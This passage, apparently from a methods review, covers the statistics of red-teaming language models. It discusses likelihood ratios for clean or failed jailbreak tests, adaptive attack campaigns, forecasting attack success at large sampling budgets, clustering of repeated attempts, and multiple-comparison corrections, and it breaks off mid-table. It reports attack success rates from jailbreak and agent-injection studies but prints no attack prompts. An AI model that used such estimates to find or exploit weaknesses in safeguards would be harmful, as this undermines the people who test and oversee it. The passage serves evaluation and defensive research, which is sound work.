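Kaur shows that whether one observed failure counts for more than a clean result depends on the rates being compared. Setting x = 1 in the general formula gives the likelihood ratio for a single failure. With 520 prompts, a worrying rate of 0.1% and an alternative of 0.05%, one failure multiplies the odds of the worrying rate by 1.54 and a clean result divides them by only 1.30, so the failure is the stronger evidence in this case.

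The balance changes as the worrying rate rises, because a clean result becomes more surprising. The two results carry equal evidence when the worrying rate is approximately:

ln(p1 / p0) / [2n(1 − p0 / p1)]

For 520 prompts and an acceptable rate of half the worrying one, this *crossing rate* is 0.133%, or 1 in 750. At that rate, a clean result divides the odds by 1.41 and a single failure multiplies them by 1.41. Above it, a clean result moves the odds further than a single failure does. The crossing rate is inversely proportional to the number of prompts, so with 100,000 prompts it is about 1 in 144,000.

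A clean result outweighs a failure that points the other way only when the worrying rate is between the crossing rate of 0.133% and twice that, 0.267%. At 0.267%, one failure is no evidence either way, and above that it favours the acceptable rate. With a worrying rate of 1% and an acceptable rate of 0.5%, 520 prompts should produce about five failures at the worrying rate and two or three at the acceptable rate. A single failure is fewer than either rate predicts, and it divides the odds of the worrying rate by 6.8, while a clean result divides them by 13.7. Kaur's statement that a clean result carries 1.4 times the evidence of a failure in this case is correct on a logarithmic scale, but the comparison is less striking than it sounds because both results favour the acceptable rate.

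The crossing rate also depends on the acceptable rate. If the acceptable rate is a hundredth of the worrying one, the crossing rate for 520 prompts rises to about 0.45%. It keeps rising without limit as the acceptable rate approaches zero, because an acceptable model would then almost never fail, which makes a single failure decisive.

A reproducible failure is also strong evidence that the model is capable of the behaviour at all. If the chance of a false alarm is 1%, such a failure multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 100. When the behaviour is rare, a clean result barely changes those odds, because a capable model would probably have passed too.

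### Adaptive campaigns

A fixed list is a weak test for rare harms because unsafe and acceptable models both usually pass it. A skilled attacker who adjusts each message to the model's last reply may distinguish them much better. If q1 is the chance that such a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, and q0 the chance against an acceptable one, the likelihood ratio of a failed campaign is (1 − q1)/(1 − q0).

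Suppose q1 is 90% and q0 is 10%. One failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 1/9, so it divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. By Kaur's calculation, if the worrying rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is 0.05%, a fixed list would need roughly 4,400 clean prompts to reduce the odds by the same factor.

The whole campaign is one trial, even if it contains a hundred messages, because q1 and q0 are success probabilities for the whole campaign. The messages are not independent, since the attacker chooses each one after reading the earlier replies. Counting each of the hundred messages as a trial would raise the ratio to the hundredth power and make modest evidence look like certainty. A second trial requires starting from scratch with a different operator or random seed.

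Even separate campaigns may not be independent. Suppose a certain kind of campaign always succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, and never succeeds against the rest. The average success rates are the same as before, but a second failed campaign against the same model adds no information, because the first already showed that the model resists this kind of campaign. Three failures therefore divide the odds that the model is unsafe by only nine, whereas assuming independence would divide them by 729.

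A high attack success rate against unsafe models (q1) doesn't by itself show how informative a failed campaign is, because that also depends on q0. If q1 and q0 are both 90%, a failure provides no evidence about which kind of model was tested. If q1 is 90% and q0 is 85%, five failed campaigns divide the odds that the model is unsafe by 7.6, which is less than one failed campaign did in the earlier example.

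A red team can measure q1 by running the campaign against a *positive control*, a reference model known to be unsafe. Kaur observes that developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their red-team procedures succeed against them. The rate against acceptable models, q0, is harder to measure because the team needs a model already known to be acceptable. An upper limit on q0 still gives a minimum value for the evidence.

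Kaur's values for q1 and q0 are illustrations, and real estimates would have wide error margins. If ten campaigns against the positive control produce nine successes, the Clopper-Pearson interval for q1 runs from 56% to almost 100%. If ten campaigns against an acceptable model produce one success, the interval for q0 runs from 0.3% to 45%. At the low ends of both intervals, a failed campaign divides the odds by 2.2 instead of 9. The estimate of q1 will also be too high if the target model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than the reference model did.

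### Forecasting from small attempt budgets

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests from the public StrongREJECT list to five open models without any attack. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one response per request, always choosing the most probable next piece of text, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful response. With 10,000 randomly sampled responses per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one. For Olmo-3-7B, that share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

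Few teams can run 10,000 attempts on every goal, so several groups have tried to predict the results of large budgets from small ones. The simplest method estimates the chance of at least one success in k attempts as 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the goal's observed success rate. This underestimates the chance because a goal with no successes in 100 attempts gets a p of zero, and therefore a predicted chance of zero for any number of attempts.

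SABER, a method from Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead assumes that the goals' true success rates follow a beta distribution, with parameters α and β. It chooses the parameters that make the observed counts of successes most probable. For large budgets, the share of goals that have not yet succeeded then shrinks according to a power law. If n is the number of attempts made on each goal and N is the larger number of interest:

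share without a success after N = share without a success after n × (n / N)^α

For example, if 20% of goals have no success after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 8% should still have none after 1,000. A small α means many goals have very low success rates, so the share with no success shrinks slowly.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 goals from HarmBench, another public list of harmful requests. They collected 10,000 attempts per goal for each of the 12 combinations of three attacks, two models and two judges to establish the true rates. From samples of 100 attempts per goal, SABER predicted the any-of-1,000 rate with a mean absolute error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple method. In its largest error, SABER predicted 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%.

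The true any-of-1,000 rates in the test were all between 72% and 100%, so the test shows that SABER can work for models that attackers usually defeat, but not that it works for models with almost clean results. After a completely clean result, SABER has nothing to extrapolate, because the best-fitting success rate for every goal is zero. Its remaining errors in the test were also more often underestimates than overestimates, and underestimates are more dangerous in a safety test.

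Shorter lists of goals made the predictions somewhat worse. The average error for the any-of-1,000 rate was 1.7 points with all 159 goals, 2.1 with 80 and 2.9 with 40. In a simulation with a fixed total of 10,000 attempts, the estimate of α was most precise with about 10 attempts on each of 1,000 goals. A team with a small list cannot spread its attempts across that many goals, however many attempts it can run.

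In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate across queries instead of attempts. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce the harmful behaviour, take the ten highest probabilities, and fit a straight line to them on a transformed scale. The scale comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They then extend the line to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

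They tested the method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, mostly using the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all their settings, 72% were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed by far more than a factor of ten. A developer can use such forecasts as a warning that a problem is likely to appear at scale, but they are too rough to certify that a rate is below a threshold. The method would be harder to defend with 50 goals, because the ten highest probabilities would be a fifth of the list.

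### The unobserved tail and unseen goals

All these forecasts depend on goals or queries whose success rates are too low to measure directly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains why. For any single goal, the chance that every attempt fails decreases exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over goals, that chance can decrease much more slowly, because a few goals have success rates so low that even many attempts will probably all fail. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, this average follows a power law only if the distribution of success rates also follows a power law near zero.

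A test with 100 attempts per goal provides little information about very low success rates. It cannot distinguish a goal with a success rate of 1 in 10,000 from one that never succeeds, since both will almost always show no successes. SABER assumes that success rates follow a beta distribution, which implies that every goal will eventually succeed. Feng and colleagues describe a variant in which some goals are unbreakable, so the any-of-k rate levels off below 100%. Choosing between the two versions requires evidence about the goals that have shown no successes. The beta distribution passed Feng and colleagues' goodness-of-fit tests in nine of the 12 combinations.

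*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar beta model and warns against simply extending the observed curve. The curve may be a sum of two power laws, one dominant at small budgets and the other at large ones, so a good fit to the first hundred attempts can give the wrong slope for the next thousand. Like the any-of-k formula, the paper's method does not cover attackers who learn from earlier replies.

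Better sampling can replace some of these assumptions with measurements. Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*: they alter the model so that it produces harmful responses more often, then weight each response by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, this method can estimate a rate of about 1 in 10,000, but it requires access to the model's weights, which outside red teams often lack. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid building a second model by repeatedly shifting samples towards partly written responses that look likely to become harmful. These methods can still miss the event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that a form of importance sampling that searches over inputs often finds none that trigger the rarest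 behaviours, and so estimates their rate as zero.

None of these methods adds goals that the red team didn't think of. Feng and colleagues state that their fitted parameters are specific to the chosen set of goals and may change with another set. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and they leave adaptive attackers to later work.

Angell and colleagues tested predictions on what they call unseen queries, which were new wordings of old requests. They produced 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, put a random 30% of the paraphrases in the evaluation set, and predicted the highest risk among the rest. Wording matters, since one paraphrase raised Qwen2.5-7B's chance of a harmful response from 0.02% to 45%. But nearly every request in the prediction set also had paraphrases in the evaluation set, so the experiment provides little evidence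 about requests on other subjects. If a model has a weakness in a subject that the list leaves out, neither more attempts on the listed goals nor a curve fitted to them will reveal it.

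## Repeated-attempt experiments: why attempts on one goal are not independent

A red team with few goals can collect more data by trying each goal many times, but attempts on the same goal tend to have similar results. Ten attempts on each of 50 goals therefore provide less information than 500 attempts on different goals. Several experiments have repeated attempts often enough to show how large this effect is.

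### How alike attempts on the same goal are

The *intraclass correlation*, written ρ (rho), measures how similar the results of attempts on the same goal are. If ρ is 0, the result of one attempt doesn't help predict the result of another attempt on that goal. If ρ is 1, all attempts on a goal have the same result.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, studied whether different safeguards fail on the same harmful requests. They first had to measure how consistently one attack succeeds on the same requests, so they ran an automated attack three times, with different random seeds, on 100 goals from the public list JailbreakBench. Each attempt was a complete search for a prompt that works and ended in one response. Against Vicuna-7B, an open model with weak safety training, the results of two runs had an average correlation of 0.620 across the 100 goals. This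 directly estimates ρ for yes-or-no results, because it compares two attempts on the same goal.

Alotaibi and Ahmed compared two separate sets of the judge's votes on identical responses and found a correlation of 0.926. The judge therefore caused little of the disagreement between runs, and most of it came from randomness in the attack.

Their paper also gives an intraclass correlation of 0.693, from a statistical model fitted to all 2,400 results with and without safeguards. This figure appears to be on a different scale. The model describes each goal by its *logit*, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the goal's success probability, and assumes that the logits follow a bell curve. The fitted standard deviation is 2.73. The usual formula for the correlation on the logit scale is:

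2.73² / (2.73² + π²/3) = 0.69

Here π²/3 is the variance of the logistic distribution, which represents the randomness of a single attempt. The paper reports that the choice of goal explains 69% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeds. The result matches that figure, so the claim is true on the logit scale but not for the yes-or-no results.

Calculations about success rates use the correlation between yes-or-no outcomes, which is lower. With the same standard deviation of 2.73, this correlation is about 0.51 if the average success rate is 50% and about 0.35 if it is 5%. Alotaibi and Ahmed did a similar conversion for pairs of safeguards. Their model predicted an average correlation of 0.487 from differences between goals alone, and they observed 0.585.

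They repeated the experiment with a second model, and then with a second kind of attack, in which a language model rewrites its prompts after reading the target's replies.

| Model and attack | Success rate without safeguards | Intraclass correlation (logit scale) | Correlation between repeated runs (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, original attack | 74% | 0.693 | 0.620 (0.564 to 0.658) |
| Llama-2-7B, original attack | 15% | 0.498 | 0.304 (0.171 to 0.504) |
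| Vicuna-7B, rewriting attack | 22% | 0.391 | 0.296 (0.178 to 0.402) |

A red team can't simply reuse another study's correlation ρ, because ρ varies with the model and the attack. It is also hard to measure. The first two runs on Llama-2-7B gave 0.504, but adding a third lowered the average to 0.304. Each run had only about 15 successes, so ρ can change a lot when a few goals switch between success and failure.

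Tests of AI agents show a similar spread between goals. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reports a test of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with 50 attempts on each of 21 scenarios. Attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time in seven scenarios, between 22% and 48% in five, and less than 20% in nine, including three with no successes. These bands imply a ρ of at least about 0.25, or near 0.5 if we assume typical success rates within each band.

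The repeated-sampling experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues supports the same conclusion. If every goal had matched the average one-shot success rate of about 20%, nearly every goal would have had at least one success in 49 tries. Instead, the share of goals with at least one success depended on how random the sampling was. At the less random settings, many goals must therefore have had success rates close to zero, and the histograms of per-goal success rates confirm this.

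Less random sampling tends to make attempts on the same goal more alike. In Miller's example, a model answers true-or-false questions with success probabilities spread evenly between 0% and 100%, which gives a ρ of one third. If the model always gives its most probable answer, it gets each question either always right or always wrong, and ρ is 1. A red team that turns off random sampling and repeats the same prompt therefore gets almost no new information. The repeats can still differ, though. In one of Alotaibi and Ahmed's checks, 6.3% of 700 responses differed from the originals despite identical prompts and no random sampling, because small arithmetic differences changed the choice between nearly tied words.

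### The design effect

A short calculation shows how ρ affects the standard error. Suppose a red team draws G goals at random and makes m attempts on each. Across the population of goals, the success probability p has mean μ and variance τ². The outcome of a single attempt on a random goal has variance μ(1 − μ) = τ² + w, where τ² comes from differences between goals and w, the average of p(1 − p), comes from chance within a goal.

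Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, add up the covariances between all pairs of attempts. Two attempts on the same goal have covariance τ², because they share the same success probability. Attempts on different goals have covariance zero. The total number of successes therefore has a variance made up of Gm terms of τ² + w and Gm(m − 1) terms of τ². Dividing by (Gm)² gives the variance of the measured success rate:

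variance = τ²/G + w/(Gm)

These are the two parts into which Miller splits the variance, and extra attempts reduce only the second. For yes-or-no results, ρ is the share of the variance that comes from differences between goals, or τ²/[μ(1 − μ)]. Substituting this into the formula gives:

variance = μ(1 − μ)/(Gm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part before the multiplication sign is the variance for Gm independent attempts. The part in square brackets is the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering multiplies that variance. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent attempts that would give an equally precise estimate.

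With 50 goals, ten attempts per goal and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 500 attempts are therefore as informative about the population of goals as 91 independent ones. If half of them succeed, the 95% margin of error is 10.3 percentage points, compared with 4.4 if the red team wrongly treats the attempts as independent. Mistakenly using the logit-scale figure of 0.693 for ρ would give a margin of 11.8 points.

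| Design (50% success rate, ρ = 0.5) | Attempts | Effective sample size | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 goals, 10 attempts each | 500 | 91 | ±10.3 points |
| 50 goals, 20 attempts each | 1,000 | 95 | ±10.0 points |
| 50 goals, unlimited attempts | Unlimited | 100 | ±9.8 points |
| 100 goals, 10 attempts each | 1,000 | 182 | ±7.3 points |
| 500 goals, 1 attempt each | 500 | 500 | ±4.4 points |

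If the red team cares only about its 50 listed goals, the term τ²/G disappears and the margin is 3.1 points.

The design effect is smaller when attempts on the same goal are less alike. In the earlier invented example with 25 successes in 500 attempts, ρ is about 0.33 and the design effect is 3.9, so the effective sample size is about 127.

Milletarì and Kundu demonstrate the error with a simulation of 20 tasks and 20 attempts per task. The average success rate was 48%. The standard error was 7.3 percentage points when they kept the attempts grouped by task, and 2.5 points when they treated all 400 attempts as independent. When they increased the number of attempts per task to 100, the incorrect standard error kept shrinking, while the correct one still reflected the small number of tasks.

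Alotaibi and Ahmed's confidence intervals treat attempts as independent. For the 74% success rate against the undefended Vicuna-7B, they give an interval of 69% to 79%, based on 300 attempts. With a ρ of 0.62 and three attempts per goal, this interval is too narrow for the population of goals, where it should be about 67% to 81%, and too wide for the 100 listed goals alone, where it should be about 71% to 77%.

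### Spending a budget on goals or attempts

However many attempts a red team makes, its effective sample size can't exceed G/ρ, where G is the number of goals and ρ is the correlation between attempts on the same goal. With 50 goals and a ρ of 0.5, the limit is 100. The first few repeats help most. In Miller's example of evenly spread success probabilities, two answers per question reduce the variance by a third compared with one, four reduce it by half, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds.

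If goals cost nothing to write, the best way to estimate a one-shot rate for the population is to make one attempt on each of as many goals as possible. In practice, someone has to write each goal, check that it is really harmful and prepare scoring instructions, and an agent test also needs a working environment. If preparing a goal costs c times as much as making an attempt, the most efficient number of attempts per goal is:

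m = √(c × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

With a ρ of 0.5 and goals that cost 25 times as much as attempts, the formula gives five attempts per goal, but the exact number matters little. A budget for 50 goals with ten attempts each would also cover 58 goals with five attempts each, which would reduce the margin only from 10.3 to 10.0 points. One attempt on each of 67 goals would cost about the same and give a margin of 12.0 points.

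The formula applies only to the one-shot rate for the population. A team that wants the any-of-100 rate still needs many attempts per goal. Repeated attempts are also the only way to improve an estimate for a fixed list of goals, as when a developer tests whether a fix worked on the goals that had caused trouble.

### Methods that allow for clustering

Miller recommends the *clustered standard error*, which estimates the effect of similar results directly from the data. Let s̄ be the overall success rate, n the total number of attempts, and s_ic the result of attempt i on goal c (1 for a success and 0 for a failure). The formula is:

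clustered SE = √[SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)]

SE is the ordinary standard error, and the sum covers every pair of different attempts i and j on the same goal. If two attempts on a goal both succeed or both fail, their term in the sum is positive and increases the standard error. If attempts on the same goal are unrelated, the terms roughly cancel out. When every goal has the same number of attempts, this method gives almost the same answer as Miller's simpler one, which scores each goal by its share of successes.

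The correction can be large in real evaluations. Miller calculated it for Anthropic models on three benchmarks with related questions. On DROP, which has several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which has ten versions of each mathematics problem in different languages, it was 1.9 times as large, which implies a ρ of about 0.28. A red team that translates 50 harmful requests into ten languages should likewise not count them as 500 goals.

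Another method is a bootstrap that resamples whole goals and keeps all the attempts on each one. Resampling individual attempts would break up the groups and give an interval that is too narrow. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages, but it is convenient for quantities whose standard error has no simple formula, such as a ratio of two any-of-k rates.

Both methods estimate the variation between goals from the goals in the sample, so they are unreliable when the sample has few goals. Replacing the multiplier 1.96 with a larger one from the t-distribution (2.01 for 50 goals, 2.26 for ten) partly corrects this. It doesn't help if the sample contains none of the rare goals on which the model is weak.

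A *mixed model* describes the variation between goals explicitly. In its simplest form, each goal's logit is a common average plus a random amount for that goal, as in Alotaibi and Ahmed's analysis. Keller and colleagues applied mixed models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. When the assumptions fitted the data, the estimated scores were close to simple averages, but the intervals for the wider population of questions were narrower.

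Mixed models also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. Keller and colleagues compared two groups of reasoning questions on which the language models averaged roughly 83%. On questions about small tables, the models answered each question more consistently, but their scores varied more between questions. On questions about logical fallacies, the reverse was true. Readers therefore can't judge how wide the interval should be from the average score alone.

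The average logit in a mixed model describes a goal of medium difficulty, which can have a very different success rate from the average over all goals. If the logits have a standard deviation of 2.73 across goals and the average success rate is 5%, attempts on a goal of medium difficulty succeed only about 0.5% of the time. A red team must therefore average the fitted probabilities over all goals before it reports a one-shot rate.

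*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, presents a Bayesian version of these models, with software. The model can have several levels, such as attempts within goals, goals within topics and topics within domains. It uses *partial pooling*, which moves each group's estimate towards the overall average, and further when the group has less data. In the invented example with 25 successes in 500 attempts, a simple model of this kind would reduce the estimate for the goal with eight successes in ten attempts from 80% to about 67%, and raise the estimate for a goal with no successes from zero to about 0.9%.

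Luettgau and colleagues recommend the method even for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, where they argue conventional tests fail. But with so little data, the result depends heavily on the priors, including the one for how much goals differ.

Bowyer and colleagues tested several methods on simulated clustered data. Each group of questions had its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution around the model's overall rate. A separate random quantity, d, controlled how much the groups differed, with ρ equal to 1/(1 + d). In small datasets, neither the textbook interval nor Miller's clustered version contained the true rate as often as it should. Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals assume independent questions, so they didn't solve the problem either. Only a Bayesian model with the correct group structure had the right coverage at all sample sizes.

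As in the simulation of independent questions, the data came from the same model and priors that the Bayesian method used, which guaranteed its average coverage. The results are good evidence that clustered standard errors need more than a few groups, but weaker evidence that a Bayesian model will work well when its assumptions about the goals are wrong.

### No successes in 500 attempts

All these methods have problems if none of the 500 attempts succeeds. The clustered standard error is zero and the interval from resampling goals has zero width, so neither improves on the textbook interval here. A mixed model without a prior has no finite best estimate, because lowering the average logit always improves the fit.

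The data also contain no information about ρ. Every goal might have a success rate of 0.1%, in which case ρ is zero. Or 1% of goals in the population might succeed every time, with none of them on the list, in which case ρ is 1. The probability of a clean result is about 61% in both cases.

Counting goals gives 0 successes out of 50 and a one-sided 95% upper bound of 5.8% on the share of goals with a successful attempt. Counting attempts gives 0 out of 500 and an upper bound of 0.6% on the share of attempts that succeed. Both calculations are correct.

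The 5.8% bound assumes that the goals are independent random draws from the population, but it requires no assumption about ρ. It applies to the any-of-10 rate, and therefore also to the one-shot rate, which can't be higher. If the team made 200 attempts per goal and still had no successes, the bound would remain 5.8%, but it would apply to the any-of-200 rate, which is a stronger claim about the model.

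The 0.6% bound is valid for the average success rate on the 50 listed goals if repeated attempts on each goal are independent. It applies to the population of goals only if all goals have the same success rate. Kaur's sample-size calculations also require approximately independent trials, so a red team can't meet a requirement of 500 prompts by running 50 prompts ten times each.

The upper bound on the population's one-shot rate lies between the two bounds and depends on ρ. If the goals' success rates follow a beta distribution, the upper bounds are as follows.

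| Assumed ρ | One-sided 95% upper bound after 0 of 500 (50 goals, 10 attempts each) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.9% |
| 0.3 | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% |
| 0.9 | 4.5% |
| 1 | 5.8% |

Even when ρ is known, the upper bound depends on how success rates are distributed across goals. If ρ is 0.5 but attempts never succeed on most goals and succeed about half the time on the rest, the bound is 3.0% instead of 2.0%. A red team could take ρ from an earlier model, but it should say so and also report the 5.8% bound, which needs no such assumption.

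Alotaibi and Ahmed made 300 attempts on 100 goals against Llama-2-7B with seven safeguards around it, and none succeeded. They describe this as finding no successful attack within the search budget, "not as a measured zero". The upper bound on the success rate is 1.0% if the 300 attempts are independent, and 3.0% if only the 100 goals count as independent.

A few successes leave almost as much uncertainty. In Anthropic's computer-use test, all five successes against Claude Opus 5 were in one of the 14 scenarios. Treating the 2,800 attempts as independent gives a standard error of 0.08 percentage points, but grouping them by scenario gives 0.18 points, which is as large as the success rate. Claude Fable 5.1 had successes in two scenarios. For the share of scenarios with at least one success in 200 attempts, the Clopper-Pearson intervals are 0.2% to 34% for Opus 5 and 2% to 43% for Fable 5.1,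 so 14 scenarios are far too few to show which model is more resistant.

### Near-duplicate attacks

Attempts can also have similar outcomes because they use similar attacks. Suppose a red team writes ten attack templates and applies each one to all 50 goals. If one template is unusually effective, it will raise the success rate on many goals. Grouping the results by goal does not account for this, because every group includes attempts that use that template.

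If the team wants to draw conclusions about other attacks of the same kind, the variance of the success rate has an extra term:

variance = goal variance/50 + template variance/10 + remaining variance/500

Suppose half of the attempts succeed, and differences between goals account for 30% of the variance in single results, differences between templates for 20%, and chance for the rest. The 95% margin of error is then 16.1 percentage points. Grouping attempts only by goal gives 8.2 points, and treating them as independent gives 4.4. The number of templates is the main limit on precision here, so adding more goals would hardly help. A mixed model can include random terms for both templates and goals.

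Alotaibi and Ahmed's results show how much the choice of attack can matter. Their original attack, which built all its prompts from the same pool of 30 sentences, succeeded in 3% of attempts (95% interval 1.6% to 5.6%) against a model protected by a separate safety classifier. The rewriting attack succeeded in 19% (15.0% to 23.8%), although it tried only about a thirtieth as many candidate prompts. Repeating the original attack more times would not have revealed the weakness that the rewriting attack exposed.

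Duplicate attacks can also enter a study by accident. In an earlier version of their work, Alotaibi and Ahmed used the same sequence of random numbers for attacks on different safeguards. When neither of two safeguards rejected a prompt or changed the search, both faced the same attack, and their results agreed for reasons unrelated to the safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed corrected this by giving every run and goal its own random seed. They checked the final prompts and found that no more than 2% were identical in any comparison between runs.

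### 1.8 million attempts on 44 behaviours

Public red-teaming competitions produce the largest datasets of repeated attempts, usually on short lists of goals. Gray Swan (2025), an AI security company, ran one in March and April 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute as its main sponsor. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI models to misbehave, and about 62,000 succeeded, but the attempts targeted only 44 harmful behaviours. *Adaptive Adversaries* describes a competition with 93,291 attempts on ten development scenarios, and the competition in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) used 41 scenarios.

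Gray Swan ranked the models by the share of attempts that succeeded, without confidence intervals. Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode had the lowest rate, 1.47% (1,613 successes in 110,089 attempts). The same model without thinking came second, at 1.61%. If all attempts were independent, the margin of error on the 1.47% would be only 0.07 percentage points, and the difference between the two rates would be statistically significant.

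With about 2,500 attempts per behaviour, even a weak correlation has a large effect. A ρ of 0.01 gives a design effect of 26, which widens the margin from 0.07 to 0.36 points. The interval for the thinking mode then runs from 1.1% to 1.8% and includes the other model's rate. Because both models faced the same behaviours, comparing them behaviour by behaviour could recover some of the lost precision, but that requires per-behaviour results, which the ranking doesn't include.

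Participants chose which behaviours to attack, so each model's overall success rate gives more weight to the behaviours that attracted more attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper about the competition, reports that new behaviours appeared each week and that participants received immediate feedback, which they could use to improve their attacks. Many attempts were therefore probably revisions of earlier ones. Two models joined near the end, and one of them, OpenAI's o3, received only 13,958 attempts. Its 2.50% success rate may reflect a different mix of behaviours and more experienced attackers.

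The competition provides clearer evidence about persistent attackers. According to Gray Swan, participants succeeded against every model on every behaviour, so the share of behaviours with at least one success was 44 out of 44 for each model, with a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval of 92% to 100%. This interval treats the 44 behaviours as a random sample, although the organisers selected them by hand. More attempts on the same behaviours would not narrow it. Raising the lower limit to 99% would require 368 behaviours, with at least one success on every one.

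## Results grids: multiple comparisons across heatmap cells

Red teams often test several attacks on several models and publish the results as a grid, usually coloured as a heatmap. Each *cell* gives the success rate of one attack against one model. Readers notice the highest and lowest cells first, which chance is most likely to have distorted. A 95% interval is reliable only if the cell was chosen in advance rather than because it stood out.

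### A grid with no real differences

Suppose a red team runs 10 attacks on 8 models, trying each of 50 goals once per cell, and every attack has a true success rate of 10% against every model. If the cells are independent, each has a 3.4% chance of showing a success rate of 2% or less and a 2.5% chance of showing 20% or more. Among the 80 cells, about three should show 2% or less, and about two should show 20% or more. On average, the lowest cell shows 1.5% and the highest 21.4%, although all the true rates are equal.

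Ordinary significance tests don't prevent the mistake. The *p-value* of a comparison is the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true rates are equal, and researchers usually declare a finding when it is below 5%. Comparing a cell with 1 success in 50 to a cell with 11 in 50 gives a p-value of about 0.4% by Fisher's exact test. That would be good evidence if the team had chosen those two cells beforehand. But 80 cells make 3,160 pairs, so testing them all at the 5% level could produce up to about 158 false findings.

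Cells with no successes have the same problem. If all 80 cells have a true rate of 10%, each has only a 0.5% chance of showing no successes, but there is a 34% chance that at least one will. The ordinary two-sided upper limit for a cell with no successes would be 7.1%, which is below its true rate.

### Why the highest cell overstates its true rate

A measured success rate is the true rate plus a chance error. The highest cell in a heatmap is likely to overstate its true rate, because a positive error helps a cell rank highest. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. The lowest cell tends to understate its true rate for the same reason.

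Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, derive its approximate size for models with equal true scores. If each is tested on N tasks, the top score is too high on average by:

overstatement ≈ δ / √N

Here δ is the expected largest chance error among the models, for a single task. It grows with the number of models and shrinks if their errors are strongly correlated. For 80 independent cells with a true rate of 10%, δ is about 0.73, so the formula gives an overstatement of 10 percentage points with 50 goals. The exact binomial figure is 11.4 points. Halving the overstatement takes about four times as many goals.

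To estimate the bias in real leaderboards, Xu and colleagues repeatedly draw a smaller sample of the tasks and rank the models on it. They measure how much higher each sample's top model scores on the sample than on the full list, then scale the average excess to the full number of tasks. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated overstatement of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points.

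In a test that ranked the models on half of the tasks and scored them on the other half, the correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73. The theory behind the correction assumes that the number of tasks grows while the number of models stays fixed, so the theory offers less assurance for 80 cells with 50 goals each. A red team can avoid the problem by retesting its highest cell on new goals and reporting only the new result.

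Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, used safety results for 44 models to measure the opposite bias, which makes the safest model look too safe. The safest model in each part of the data had a harm rate of zero. When they instead chose the safest model using the other parts, its harm rate on the held-out part averaged 11.3%. Most of that gap arose because the held-out requests came from different categories of harm. With random splits, the gap was 3.0 percentage points.

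### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

Corrections for multiple comparisons apply to a *family*, the set of tests that a team decides to treat together. The *family-wise error rate* is the chance of at least one false finding in the family. This rate is 98% for 80 independent tests at the 5% level when there are no real differences.

Under the Bonferroni correction, a result counts as significant only if its p-value is at or below 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests. This keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5%, regardless of how the tests depend on each other.

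Holm's method gives the same guarantee and never finds less. It starts by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, gives the rule for the k-th smallest:

p(k) ≤ 0.05 / (m − k + 1)

The method moves up the list, rejecting each hypothesis until a p-value fails this condition. After that it rejects no more, even if a later p-value would meet its own threshold.

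Benjamini and Hochberg's method controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false findings among the findings declared. It looks for the largest k that satisfies:

p(k) ≤ 0.05 × k / m

It then counts the k smallest p-values as findings, including any that missed their own thresholds. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively related in a certain way. If there are no real differences, every finding is false, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate.

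The following invented example has eight tests. Without correction, six p-values are below 5%.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 |
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.00625 | 0.00714 | 0.01250 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.00625 | 0.00833 | 0.01875 |
| 4 | 0.026 | 0.00625 | 0.01000 | 0.02500 |
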